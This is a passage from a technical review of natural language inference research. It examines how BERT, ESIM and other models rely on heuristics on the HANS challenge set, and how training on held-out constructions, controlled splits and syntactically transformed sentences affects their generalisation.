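DA scored only 0.26 on non-entailed overlap pairs, although it had trained on 30,000 examples of the right kind. DA is a bag-of-words model, which has no information about word order, so with any given premise it must give the same label to "The managers helped the senators" and "The senators helped the managers". If the premise entails only one of them, DA gets exactly one right, so its balanced accuracy on such pairs cannot exceed 0.50. Dasgupta and colleagues measured exactly 50% for another bag-of-words model on comparatives that differed only in word order.

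This failure is a model limit because it follows from how the model works, and no number of examples could help.

DA's other scores fit this explanation. Four of the five non-entailed overlap constructions have an entailed counterpart that looks the same if word order is ignored. The exception is the subject–object swap, because no entailed HANS pair has exactly the same words in both sentences. A model that got every swap right and answered "entailment" on the other four constructions would score 0.20, not far from DA's 0.26. On the constituent pairs, the answer usually depends on a single word such as "unless", "or" or "probably", which DA can use. Its score on the non-entailed ones rose from 0.03 to 1.00, so its earlier failure there came from a gap in the training data and not from the model limit that affects the overlap pairs.

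### Withholding six constructions at a time

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that BERT and ESIM could have scored highly by memorising templates. They therefore ran five more experiments. In each, they trained the models on MNLI plus 24 of the 30 subcases and tested them on the other six, which were one entailed and one non-entailed subcase for each heuristic. They held out each subcase exactly once.

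The table gives BERT's accuracy on the 15 non-entailed subcases. The comparison is with their single BERT run on MNLI alone.

| Heuristic | Withheld construction | Example of a non-entailed pair | MNLI alone | MNLI plus 24 other subcases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Subject–object swap | The judge saw the actor. → The actor saw the judge. | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Overlap | Prepositional phrase | The judge near the actor saw the doctor. → The doctor saw the actor. | 0.25 | 0.97 |
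| Overlap | Relative clause | The judge saw the actor who the doctor helped. → The actor saw the doctor. | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Overlap | Conjunction | The judge saw the actor and the doctor. → The actor saw the doctor. | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Overlap | Passive | The judge was seen by the actor. → The judge saw the actor. | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Subsequence | Clause after a verb (NP/S) | The judge heard the actor slept. → The judge heard the actor. | 0.02 | 0.10 |
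| Subsequence | Prepositional phrase on subject | The judge near the actor slept. → The actor slept. | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Subsequence | Relative clause on subject | The judge that saw the actor slept. → The actor slept. | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Subsequence | Shortened relative clause (MV/RR) | The judge paid in the office slept. → The judge paid in the office. | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Subsequence | Opening clause without a comma (NP/Z) | Before the judge left the actor slept. → The judge left the actor. | 0.10 | 0.57 |
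| Constituent | Clause under a preposition | Unless the judge slept, the actor ran. → The judge slept. | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Constituent | Clause outside it | Unless the judge slept, the actor ran. → The actor ran. | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Constituent | Clause under a verb | The judge said that the actor slept. → The actor slept. | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Constituent | Disjunction | The judge slept, or the actor ran. → The actor ran. | 0.01 | 0.44 |
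| Constituent | Adverb | Probably the judge slept. → The judge slept. | 0.08 | 0.84 |

BERT scored 1.00 on swaps, although the added examples contained none. In the overlap group, it also scored 0.97 on prepositional phrases and 0.84 on relative clauses. But it scored 0.00 on passives, 0.08 on conjunctions and 0.10 on the NP/S pairs, in which the apparent object of the first verb is actually the subject of another.

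BERT's average accuracy on the 15 non-entailed constructions rose from 0.12 to 0.56, but its average on the entailed ones fell from 0.98 to 0.73. The new errors on entailed pairs offset more than half of the improvement on non-entailed pairs. Balanced accuracy on withheld subcases was 0.64, compared with 0.55 after training on MNLI alone and 1.00 after training on all 30 subcases.

ESIM did as well as BERT when trained on all 30 subcases, but its balanced accuracy on withheld subcases was only 0.53, so results from full training are a poor guide to carry-over. ESIM matched BERT on swaps (1.00) and nearly matched it on prepositional phrases (0.96), so carry-over to these two constructions does not require pre-training like BERT's. On relative clauses, ESIM scored 0.04 and BERT 0.84, and on clauses under a verb, ESIM scored 0.00 and BERT 0.98. BERT's pre-training may explain these differences,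 but the two models also process sentences differently, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. BERT did worse than ESIM on the clause outside a preposition, with a balanced accuracy of 0.57 against ESIM's 0.89.

### Look-alikes with the opposite label

One experiment withheld the entailed passives from the added training examples and kept the non-entailed ones, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" with "The senators helped the managers". Every passive premise among the added examples therefore had the label "non-entailment", and a model could get them all right by learning that a passive premise entails nothing. That rule gives the wrong label for entailed passives in the test set, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with "The tourists supported the authors". BERT's score on these fell from 1.00 after training on MNLI alone to 0.00 after training with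 the added examples, and McCoy and colleagues think it likely that BERT had learned such a rule.

Another experiment did the reverse, withholding the non-entailed passives from training and keeping the entailed ones. BERT again scored 0.00, but it had done so before, so the original overlap heuristic could equally explain the result. BERT's fall from 1.00 to 0.00 in the other experiment is better evidence that the look-alikes misled the model. ESIM, SPINN and DA also scored 0.00 in both experiments.

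Conjunctions fit this explanation only in part, because training on similar sentences with the opposite label does not always mislead a model. When the entailed conjunctions of the overlap group stayed in training, BERT's score on the non-entailed ones fell from 0.39 to 0.08, as with passives. But when the non-entailed conjunctions stayed in training, BERT's score on the entailed ones rose from 0.77 to 1.00.

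A broader version of the explanation might cover the NP/S and MV/RR pairs, on which BERT scored 0.10 and 0.07. In both constructions, the hypothesis is the opening words of the premise. The same is true of several entailed subcases that stayed in training, such as "The authors called the judges near the doctor", which entails "The authors called the judges". BERT may have stopped using the general subsequence heuristic but still used a narrower one, that a premise entails its own opening words. McCoy and colleagues did not test this.

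The fairness of the passive test is debatable. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a test of generalisation is fair only if the training data contain enough information to support the generalisation. The added examples contained passives with only one of the two labels, so they supported the rule "passives entail nothing" just as well as the correct one. An English speaker would reject that rule because they know how passives work. BERT evidently didn't use such knowledge, but the result does not show that BERT lacked the knowledge or could not have learned it. When the training data included both kinds of passive, BERT got both right. Geiger and colleagues also built artificial datasets that were provably fair by their criterion, and standard neural models still failed on them, so unfair tests cannot explain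 every failure to generalise.

Look-alikes, which share a construction's syntax but not its meaning, remain difficult for larger models. "She hammered the metal flat" implies that the hammering made the metal flat. "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" has the same syntax, but the burying did not make the scholars alive. Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned two language models with about 8 billion parameters on NLI pairs for eight constructions, including the one in the hammering sentence. They then tested the models on two sets of handwritten pairs, one for the same constructions and one that included look-alikes.

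| Model | Same constructions, before and after | Set with look-alikes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57%, 66% | 33%, 39% |
| Mistral 8B | 49%, 63% | 36%, 37% |

Guessing among three labels would give 33%, so Llama started at chance on the look-alikes and ended only slightly above it. In an earlier study, people scored 90% on the first set and 83% on the second. The fine-tuning verbs did not recur in the model's own test portion, but many of the training pairs were repetitive and easy. In a sample of 100, some entailed hypotheses were close copies of the premise. Harder training pairs might have led to more transfer.

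### Reading both labels together

BERT scored 1.00 on clauses under a preposition, in pairs such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" with "The senators ran". The same experiment also withheld the entailed version from training, which has "because" or a similar word in place of "unless", and BERT scored 0.03 on it. BERT answered "non-entailment" to nearly every pair of either type without distinguishing "because" from "unless", so the 1.00 is not evidence that training on other constructions carried over.

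Seven pairs of subcases allow this kind of check, because one experiment withheld both members.

| Contrast | Non-entailed | Entailed | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy, MNLI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases (overlap group) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Relative clauses (overlap group) | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Adverbs: "probably" and "certainly" | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
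| "Or" and "and" between clauses | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Clause under a verb: "said" and "remembered" | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Clause outside a preposition: "unless" and "although" | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Clause under a preposition: "unless" and "because" | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

For the last contrast, BERT trained on MNLI alone recognised half of the non-entailed pairs and all of the entailed ones, but it lost that ability when the examples were added. A likely cause is the NP/Z subcase, which stayed in the training data. As in this contrast, its premises begin with a word like "before" and its hypotheses start from the first clause, but its label is always "non-entailment".

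The adverbs are the best example of useful transfer. None of the added examples began with an adverb, so BERT must have learned the difference between "certainly" and "probably" from MNLI or in pre-training. After training on MNLI alone, it hardly used that difference. Adding the other 24 subcases discouraged it from treating complete clauses as entailed, and it then classified most sentences with either type of adverb correctly. The Missed Connection Hypothesis would predict this result.

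McCoy and colleagues report only one result per model and experiment, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, though a change from 1.00 to 0.03 is unlikely to be.

### Carry-over to comparatives

A test from outside HANS avoids the risk that the withheld subcases are too similar to those used in training. McCoy and colleagues tested the BERT model trained on all 30 subcases on two sets of comparative sentences from Dasgupta and colleagues. HANS contains no comparatives and uses a different vocabulary, and its sentences are plausible, while many of the comparatives are not.

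In the original comparatives, a premise such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" has two hypotheses, one that repeats it and one that swaps the woman and the man. Both use exactly the same words as the premise, so only word order distinguishes the entailed hypothesis from the contradictory one. The longer sentences add descriptions. For example, one compares "the famous and arrogant cat" with "the dog with glasses in a white dress".

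| Training data | Short, non-entailed | Short, entailed | Long, non-entailed | Long, entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| MNLI plus 30,000 HANS-like pairs | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The gain on short pairs, from 0.28 to 0.73, is large. Min and colleagues later reported the same two figures for a different experiment, in which they added only sentences with subject and object swapped and tested on HANS. The score of 1.00 on entailed pairs rules out a model that answers "non-entailment" to everything, but this control is easy to pass because each entailed hypothesis is a copy of its premise. A model could do well by answering "entailment" to copies and "non-entailment" to anything reordered, without understanding comparatives.

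Even that rule should have worked on the long pairs, but the score on them rose only from 0.26 to 0.33. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the added examples helped more with short sentences because most HANS sentences are short. If so, what BERT learned about word order depended on the length of the sentences it learned from.

### Controlled splits: sentence complexity and verbs

HANS was not built to separate length from other differences. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) designed datasets to separate such differences by varying one property at a time between the training and test examples, such as sentence complexity, the verb, or the range of numbers.

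They began with real premises from MNLI, including one about allies who "aren't willing to lend us their air bases". In each premise they replaced at least four phrases with slots, keeping only the words that mattered for the inference. Crowdworkers then wrote six fillings for each slot, all within one word of the original phrase's length. Combining these fillings in every possible way produced hundreds of premises with nearly the same structure. A program generated the matching hypotheses and their labels.

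One dataset covers the dative alternation, the choice between "lend Italy some land" and "lend some land to Italy". For a premise such as "The bank lent Italy some land", the program would produce two entailed hypotheses and one contradictory one:

- "The bank lent some land to Italy" (entailed).
- "The bank lent some land" (entailed).
- "The bank lent Italy", where Italy becomes the thing lent (contradiction).

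The dataset has 28 premise templates and about 91,000 pairs. Rozen and colleagues called a template simple if it had fewer than 16 words and the verb was near the top of the parse tree. Complex templates had more than 25 words and a verb deeper in the tree. The rest were medium.

After training on MNLI, BERT-base labelled 99.9% of the entailed pairs correctly but only 2.3% of the contradictory ones. It has the same bias on HANS, probably for the same reason, which is that the hypotheses reuse almost all of their words from the premise. Ordinary inoculation with up to 4,000 examples of all levels of complexity raised accuracy on the contradictory pairs to about 90% and lowered MNLI accuracy by about 2%. Training and test examples came from different templates, so BERT had not just memorised whole sentences. By the standards of Liu and colleagues, this result points to a gap in the training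 data.

The controlled splits confirmed part of that conclusion. Accuracy stayed about the same when the test sentences had a dative verb that BERT had not seen in training, so BERT had learned something more general than a fact about "lend". Training on complex sentences also prepared it for simple ones. But BERT did noticeably worse on complex sentences after training only on simple ones than after training on complex ones. Rozen and colleagues conclude that it did not learn the alternation separately from the positions of the phrases, and that inoculation for datives needs varied syntax much more than varied verbs.

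### Deeper and longer sentences

In one set of experiments, a much larger training set did not remove this dependence on sentence structure unless its examples also covered the new structures. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, trained models on up to 300,000 generated pairs about quantifiers such as "some" and "no". With "some", a more general word can replace a specific one, so "Some puppies ran" entails "Some dogs ran". With "no", the direction reverses, so "No cats ran" entails "No small cats ran".

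BERT combined familiar parts well when the structure stayed the same. In one experiment, its training data paired every quantifier with one kind of replacement, and one quantifier with every kind of replacement. It scored around 75% on the unseen combinations, and 100% after training on two more quantifiers with all the replacements. Accuracy then dropped significantly when an adverb such as "slowly" came at the front of both sentences, although this does not affect the inference.

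Nesting had a larger effect. The simplest sentences have depth 1, and each clause nested inside another, as in "animals which chased some dogs", adds a level. After training on depths 1 and 2, BERT scored as follows, where guessing would give 50%:

| Depth of test sentences | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% |
| 2 | 100.0% |
| 3 | 75.2% |
| 4 | 55.0% |
| 5 | 49.9% |

When the training data also included depth 3, BERT scored 100% at depth 3 and 77.9% at depth 4, but only 53.5% at depth 5. Each time, the improvement extended about one level beyond the training examples. Training on deeper sentences helped even less with shallower ones. A BERT trained only on depth 3 scored 100% at that depth and about 50% at depths 1 and 2. With the datives, by contrast, training on complex sentences did prepare BERT for simple ones. The quantifier model had no other NLI training, which may explain part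 of the difference.

Mixing MNLI with the generated pairs did not solve the problem. BERT's MNLI accuracy barely changed (84.4%, compared with 84.6% without the added pairs), but after training on depths 1 and 2 it scored only 67.8% at depth 3. One reason Yanaka and colleagues give is that models learn heuristics from MNLI that work against entailment pairs where the hypothesis has a word the premise lacks, as can happen with a premise like "No cats ran".

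### Passing the inoculation test and failing on new numbers

The second dataset from Rozen and colleagues shows that a model can pass the usual inoculation test without learning the skill being tested. Its sentences contain a number, sometimes after "more than" or "less than". For example, if a marriage lasted more than 7 years, it lasted more than 2 years and did not last less than 5. It may or may not have lasted exactly 8. The program changed the number and the phrase before it to produce 22 hypotheses for each premise template, covering all three labels. The dataset has 30 premise templates and about 602,000 pairs, with numbers from 2 to 999.

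After training on MNLI, BERT scored 39.8% and got only 1.7% of the neutral pairs right. Fine-tuning raised the score substantially after 10,000 examples and to nearly 100% after 100,000, again with training and test sentences from different templates. It also lowered performance on MNLI by up to 6.5%, which under the three inoculation outcomes already makes it doubtful that the problem was only a gap in the original training data. The challenge score alone would suggest that it was, and that BERT had learned to compare numbers.

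Rozen and colleagues then kept the sentence templates the same and changed the numbers. They trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49, and it did well on new examples in that range. On numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples, and further examples no longer seemed to help. Results for numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 were much like those for 200 to 299.

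Sentence complexity mattered much less here than for datives. After 3,000 examples, training on sentences simpler or more complex than the test sentences changed accuracy by at most 3.2%. The relevant words, such as "more than 7", are next to each other, so BERT can probably find them whatever the sentence's structure.

BERT's failure on new number ranges overturns the earlier conclusion, which took success on new examples to mean that BERT had learned the inference. A model that had learned to compare numbers would do about as well comparing 245 with 260 as comparing 35 with 40. The ordinary test could not reveal the problem because it used new sentences but drew its numbers from the same range as the training data. Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT mostly memorised which of two particular numbers is larger, and they call the failure an inherent weakness of the model.

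Memorisation is plausible for the narrow range. The 20 numbers from 30 to 49 form only 400 ordered pairs, so 20,000 examples could show each pair about 50 times. Memorisation is less plausible as a full explanation of the first result, because the numbers from 2 to 999 form almost a million ordered pairs, far more than 100,000 examples could cover. BERT probably learned some regularity within that range, so training on a wide range might carry over more widely than training on 20 numbers. "Inherent weakness" may therefore be too strong, but the narrow-range test does show that passing the ordinary test is not enough to establish a data gap.

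In *Curriculum*, Chen and Gao (2022) later found the same problem across many kinds of inference. They collected datasets for 36 kinds, from negation and comparatives to puns and physical common sense. They took a RoBERTa-large already trained on four NLI datasets and inoculated it with 10 to 1,000 examples per label. The model reached high accuracy on about 64% of the 36 kinds. They then split each dataset into simple and hard halves, trained the model on each half and tested it on both. An example counted as simple if a model predicted the correct label much better with the text than without it. RoBERTa did well on both halves, whichever it was trained on, for only 22.2% of the datasets. For 58.3%, it did well on the half it was trained on but poorly on the other.

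Relations between entities show how large the difference can be. Ordinary inoculation brought accuracy to 90.9%. In the split test, RoBERTa scored as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on simple half | Tested on hard half |
|---|---|---|
| Simple half | 83% | 38% |
| Hard half | 53% | 98% |

Oddly, the hard half was easier to learn than the simple one. The split may have sorted the examples by a shortcut that works in the simple half and fails in the hard half, so that training on one half taught the wrong answers for the other. If so, the low scores exaggerate the difficulty of ordinary generalisation, but they also mean that the 90.9% was partly due to a shortcut. On a third of the datasets, a model that saw only the hypothesis also reached high accuracy, which supports the suspicion of shortcuts in the collection as a whole.

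### Simple training pairs and harder tests

Training on simple examples sometimes helps with harder ones. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Simple but Challenging*, tested BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and DeBERTa on very short sentences. After training on MNLI or SNLI, all of these models got less than 35.4% correct. They tended to treat "The apple is expensive" as contradicting "The banana is expensive", as if both had to describe the same fruit. BERT and RoBERTa also judged that a sentence about an expensive apple and a sweet orange entails "The apple is sweet". This second error closely resembles the conjunction errors on HANS, where the model attaches words to the wrong noun.

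Luo and colleagues added 6,000 simple pairs to the training data, equal to about 1.5% of MNLI or 1% of SNLI. Accuracy on the simple test pairs rose to nearly 100%, and the models largely kept their accuracy on the original tasks. To check whether the models had only memorised the patterns, the researchers built two harder test sets from real MNLI and SNLI sentences. The first joined two unrelated sentences with "and" and attached the predicate of one to the subject of the other. All the models improved on it, by up to 56.9 percentage points. The second paired premises with randomly chosen hypotheses. Most models improved on this set too, but three got worse: DeBERTa-base trained on MNLI with the added pairs, and BERT-base and RoBERTa-base trained on SNLI with them.

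These gains are hard to interpret because the correct label for every pair in the simple and harder test sets was meant to be "neutral". A model could therefore improve just by answering "neutral" more often, and balanced accuracy cannot detect this when a test set contains only one label. However, the 6,000 added pairs had equal numbers of all three labels, and the models kept their accuracy on MNLI and SNLI, where two thirds of the pairs are not neutral. Both facts count against a general shift towards "neutral". Such a shift in every model would also make it hard to explain why three models got worse on random pairs. The models may still have shifted more narrowly, for instance by answering "neutral" whenever a premise joins two statements with "and".

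HANS is a better check because half of its pairs are entailed. Luo and colleagues report that accuracy generally improved on the subsequence and constituent groups, by up to 13.3%. They left out the lexical overlap group because some of their models had already scored as high as 98.5% on it, although BERT-base could still have improved substantially there. Training on simple pairs therefore raised HANS accuracy for at least some models, but by much less than it raised accuracy on the tests where every answer was "neutral".

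## Adding inverted and passive sentences to the training set

McCoy and colleagues built their 30,000 added pairs from HANS's own templates. Min and colleagues added far fewer, at most 1,215, and made them from MNLI sentences by swapping subject and object or turning active sentences into passive ones. These pairs differ from HANS in vocabulary and sentence structure, so BERT cannot use them to memorise the templates. If training on them still raises BERT's HANS score, BERT must have learned something more general, although that could be another shortcut.

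### What each hypothesis predicts

Min and colleagues designed the experiment to test their two explanations of BERT's failures. Under the Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT has the grammar but does not use it, so a few examples of one construction should help with others too. Under the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, BERT lacks the grammar, so it should need more examples, and examples of one construction should help little with others.

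These predictions are loose, partly because neither hypothesis specifies how many examples count as few. Quick improvement could also mean that BERT has learned a crude new rule, such as answering "neutral" whenever the hypothesis sentence rearranges the premise's words. That rule would carry over to other non-entailed constructions, but it would lower accuracy on entailed pairs in which the words change places. The results on entailed pairs therefore matter as much here as the results on non-entailed ones.

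### From an MNLI sentence to a training pair

A program searched MNLI for suitable hypotheses, using the parse trees that come with the corpus. A hypothesis qualified if it met four conditions:

- The verb of its main clause had a subject and exactly one object.
- Both were full noun phrases and not personal pronouns such as "me".
- The verb was not a form of "be" or "have".
- The pair did not come from the telephone conversations, which are noisier than the other genres.

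Inversion swaps the subject and the object, keeping the tense and making the verb agree with its new subject, so "The movie stars Matt Dillon and Gary Sinise" becomes "Matt Dillon and Gary Sinise star the movie". Passivisation puts the sentence in the passive voice without changing its meaning, so "The detective followed the suspect" becomes "The suspect was followed by the detective".

The altered sentence is always the hypothesis of the new pair, and Min and colleagues tried two ways of giving it a premise. The "original premise" strategy keeps the MNLI premise. The "transformed hypothesis" strategy replaces it with the unaltered hypothesis, so each pair consists of a sentence and its transformation. This strategy works with any suitable sentence, so it doesn't need an NLI corpus.

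The table shows all the strategies applied to one MNLI pair. The pair's premise, "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection", entails its hypothesis, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos".

| Strategy | Premise of the new pair | Hypothesis of the new pair | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, original premise | The MNLI premise | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection. | Non-entailment |
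| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | The MNLI hypothesis | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection. | Non-entailment |
| Passivisation, original premise | The MNLI premise | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection. | Entailment |
| Passivisation, transformed hypothesis | The MNLI hypothesis | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection. | Entailment |
| Passivisation, transformed hypothesis | The MNLI hypothesis | This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos. | Non-entailment |
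| Random shuffling | The MNLI premise with its words in random order | collection This Grecos El small 16 contains. | Random |

Inversion with the original premise uses only entailed MNLI pairs and changes their label to neutral. Inversion with the transformed hypothesis discards the premise, so it can use pairs with any label, and it always labels the result neutral. Passivisation with the original premise keeps the pair's label. Passivisation with the transformed hypothesis produces two pairs from each source sentence. The entailed pair uses the plain passive, and the non-entailed pair inverts the sentence before making it passive.

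Min and colleagues also tested combined sets, which they made by merging the inverted and passive pairs and discarding half at random. They tested other sets that contained only the entailed passives or only the non-entailed ones.

### Sizes, runs and the shuffling control

Each set came in three sizes: 101, 405 and 1,215 pairs. The largest size was all that inversion with the original premise could yield, and Min and colleagues held the other strategies to the same number. Compared with the 392,702 pairs in the MNLI training set, the three sizes come to about 0.03%, 0.1% and 0.3%. (They put the training set at 297,000 pairs, but a sample log in *syntactic-augmentation-nli*, the code repository of Min, McCoy and colleagues, records 36,929 training steps with the largest set. Three passes through 392,702 + 1,215 pairs, at BERT's usual 32 pairs per step, give exactly that number.)

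The researchers added one set at a time to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT-base for three epochs. They did this five times for each set, except for inversion with the transformed hypothesis, which worked best and which they ran 15 times. The baseline is the 100 earlier runs on MNLI alone. The repeated runs differed in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples, but they used the same added pairs because the researchers drew each set only once. Averaging the runs therefore reduces the effect of randomness in training, but not the effect of which 101 or 405 sentences went into the set.

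The shuffled pairs are a control. Perhaps BERT doesn't need grammatical examples, only examples showing that nothing can be reliably inferred from a sentence without its word order. Scrambled sentences with random labels would show this just as well, so if they helped as much as inversion did, the grammar of the added sentences would not matter.

### Scores on the non-entailed overlap pairs

| Added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
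|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, original premise | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Passivisation, original premise | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Combined, original premise | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Passivisation, transformed hypothesis | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Combined, transformed hypothesis | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Entailed passives only | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
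| Non-entailed passives only | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Random shuffling | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Without added pairs, BERT scored 0.28. Inversion with the transformed hypothesis raised this to 0.46 with 101 pairs, 0.71 with 405 and 0.73 with 1,215, so most of the improvement came between 101 and 405 pairs. The largest passivisation set of the same type reached 0.31, slightly less than the 0.35 of the largest shuffled set. Min and colleagues conclude that shuffling did not improve on the baseline. Accuracy on MNLI was 0.84 with every set except one, where it was 0.85.

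The smaller differences in the table are hard to trust. *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) notes that BERT-base can score anywhere from 6% to 54% on these pairs depending only on the random seed. In the three later runs by Ravuru and Srivastava, the standard deviation was 9.8 percentage points, about as large as the mean of 9.5%. Averaging five runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, which may be why scores for the combined sets with the original premise go from 0.42 to 0.25 and back up to 0.36 as the sets grow. The rise from 0.28 to above 0.70 is too large for noise to explain, and it appears at two sizes with 15 runs each.

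### Why one kind of inversion worked best

Min and colleagues suggest that passives helped less because they contain overt markers such as the word "by". BERT may have learned to use word order only when it sees such a marker, and most HANS sentences have none. However, training on passives did not help even with the passives in HANS, where this explanation would lead us to expect an improvement. BERT scored 0.01 on the non-entailed passives after training with the largest passivisation set, and 0.13 after training with the largest inversion set. This may be partly because the hypothesis is passive in the added pairs, whereas the premise is passive in the HANS pairs.

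Inversion also did not always beat passivisation. With the original premise, 1,215 passive pairs brought BERT to 0.54 and 1,215 inverted pairs to 0.44. The combination of inversion with the transformed hypothesis stands out, and a likely reason is that only these pairs directly contradict the overlap heuristic. "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" uses exactly the words of "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", apart from the verb ending. The passive version adds "is" and "by". With the original premise, the inverted hypothesis has "contain", which the premise lacks. BERT could classify both of those pairs correctly while still predicting that a premise entails any hypothesis made only of its words.

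The combined sets fit this explanation. About half the pairs in each are inversions, so the transformed-hypothesis sets can be ranked by how many inverted pairs they contain.

| Inverted pairs | Set | Non-entailed overlap |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | Combined, 101 | 0.32 |
| 101 | Inversion, 101 | 0.46 |
| About 200 | Combined, 405 | 0.64 |
| 405 | Inversion, 405 | 0.71 |
| About 600 | Combined, 1,215 | 0.71 |
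| 1,215 | Inversion, 1,215 | 0.73 |

The scores rise steadily and then level off, with or without passives in the set. Min and colleagues describe inversion alone as more effective than the combination. That is true for sets of equal size, but the combined sets have only half as many inverted pairs. They do about as well as inversion-only sets with the same number of inverted pairs.

Inversion might have worked simply because every inverted pair has the label "neutral", which could have made BERT more likely to answer "non-entailment" when two sentences share their words. The shuffling control cannot rule this out, because its labels were random. The non-entailed passives are a better check. They also have only one label and high overlap, but they raised the score to no more than 0.45, so having only one label is not enough to produce inversion's 0.73. This check is imperfect too, because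 BERT could have learned from the passives to answer "non-entailment" only when the hypothesis contains "by".

### The entailed pairs change the ranking

BERT got worse on entailed pairs. The table also includes balanced accuracy on the overlap group, calculated from the two columns before it.

| Training data | Entailed overlap | Non-entailed overlap | Balanced accuracy, overlap | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
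| MNLI | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| MNLI + 101 inverted | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| MNLI + 405 inverted | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| MNLI + 1,215 inverted | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| MNLI + 405 combined | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Adding the 1,215 inversions gave the highest accuracy on non-entailed pairs, but adding the 405 combined pairs gave the highest balanced accuracy, both within the overlap group and on HANS as a whole. In the overlap group, the inversions raised accuracy by 0.45 on non-entailed pairs and lowered it by 0.19 on entailed ones, while the combined set raised it by 0.36 and lowered it by only 0.04. The combined set probably lost less because roughly a quarter of it was entailed passives, from which BERT could learn that a sentence can be rearranged without changing its meaning.

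The combined set's lead on the whole of HANS is only 0.02 or 0.03 and is based on five runs. Min and colleagues give entailed scores for only this combined set, so another might do better. Even so, anyone who wants a model that does well on all of HANS, not just the half that BERT used to fail, has more reason to choose the mixture. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), by the same first author, uses the combined set's overall score of 0.65 to represent the 2020 method.

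With 1,215 inversions added to the training set, BERT's accuracy was similar on entailed and non-entailed overlap pairs (0.77 and 0.73). Min and colleagues infer that BERT had not adopted the heuristic, and its bias towards "entailment" had indeed gone on these pairs. But it still got about a quarter of each kind wrong, so it had not learned to use word order reliably.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a simple linear classifier that relies on several shortcuts at once. Training it against one shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group of examples, but can lower accuracy on groups where that shortcut favoured the correct label and outweighed others that favoured the wrong one. Word overlap favours the correct label on entailed HANS pairs. BERT is not a linear classifier, so the result applies only by analogy, but it suggests that some loss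 of accuracy on those pairs is to be expected and needn't mean that the added data are bad.

The results favour the missed connection explanation for basic word order. A BERT that could not tell subjects from objects would be unlikely to reach 0.64 on the non-entailed overlap pairs and 0.92 on the entailed ones after 405 examples, about 200 of them inversions. The results are weaker evidence about other parts of grammar. Min and colleagues think that BERT's representation of passives may be inadequate, and that passives would need a much larger set. Building one would not require collecting NLI data, because the transformed-hypothesis strategy works on any text, but they warn that sentences from a different domain could lower accuracy on MNLI.

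If the Missed Connection Hypothesis is right, strengthening the connection inside the model should help even without new training examples. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google. The researchers identified attention heads that help the model handle phrases displaced from their usual position, as in questions and relative clauses. Attention heads are the parts of the network that pass information between words. Multiplying the output of these heads by 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%, and multiplying it by 0.8 lowered accuracy to 51.6%. Both changes are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the model was still close to chance, and overall accuracy does not show whether both halves of HANS improved.

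### Absurd sentences and wrong labels

Swapping subject and object in real sentences often produces nonsense, such as "A lot of noise made the carriage". The rule also gives some pairs the wrong label. It labels "The buyer met the seller" and "The seller met the buyer" as neutral, although if the first is true, the second very probably is too. Min and colleagues knew of both problems and found no loss of accuracy on MNLI, but 1,215 pairs among almost 400,000 were very unlikely to reduce accuracy noticeably.

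Absurd sentences had also complicated an earlier experiment. In *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018) added 129,832 passive hypotheses to SNLI, along with 39,482 reversed passives labelled as contradictions. For example, they turned "A woman is using a large umbrella" into "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". They left out verbs such as "meet" and "kiss", for which the reversed sentence can also be true. They trained DA, ESIM and a pre-trained transformer from OpenAI.

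| Model | Reversed passives, before | Reversed passives, after |
|---|---|---|
| DA | 1% | 50% |
| ESIM | 1% | 98% |
| Pre-trained transformer | 5% | 99% |

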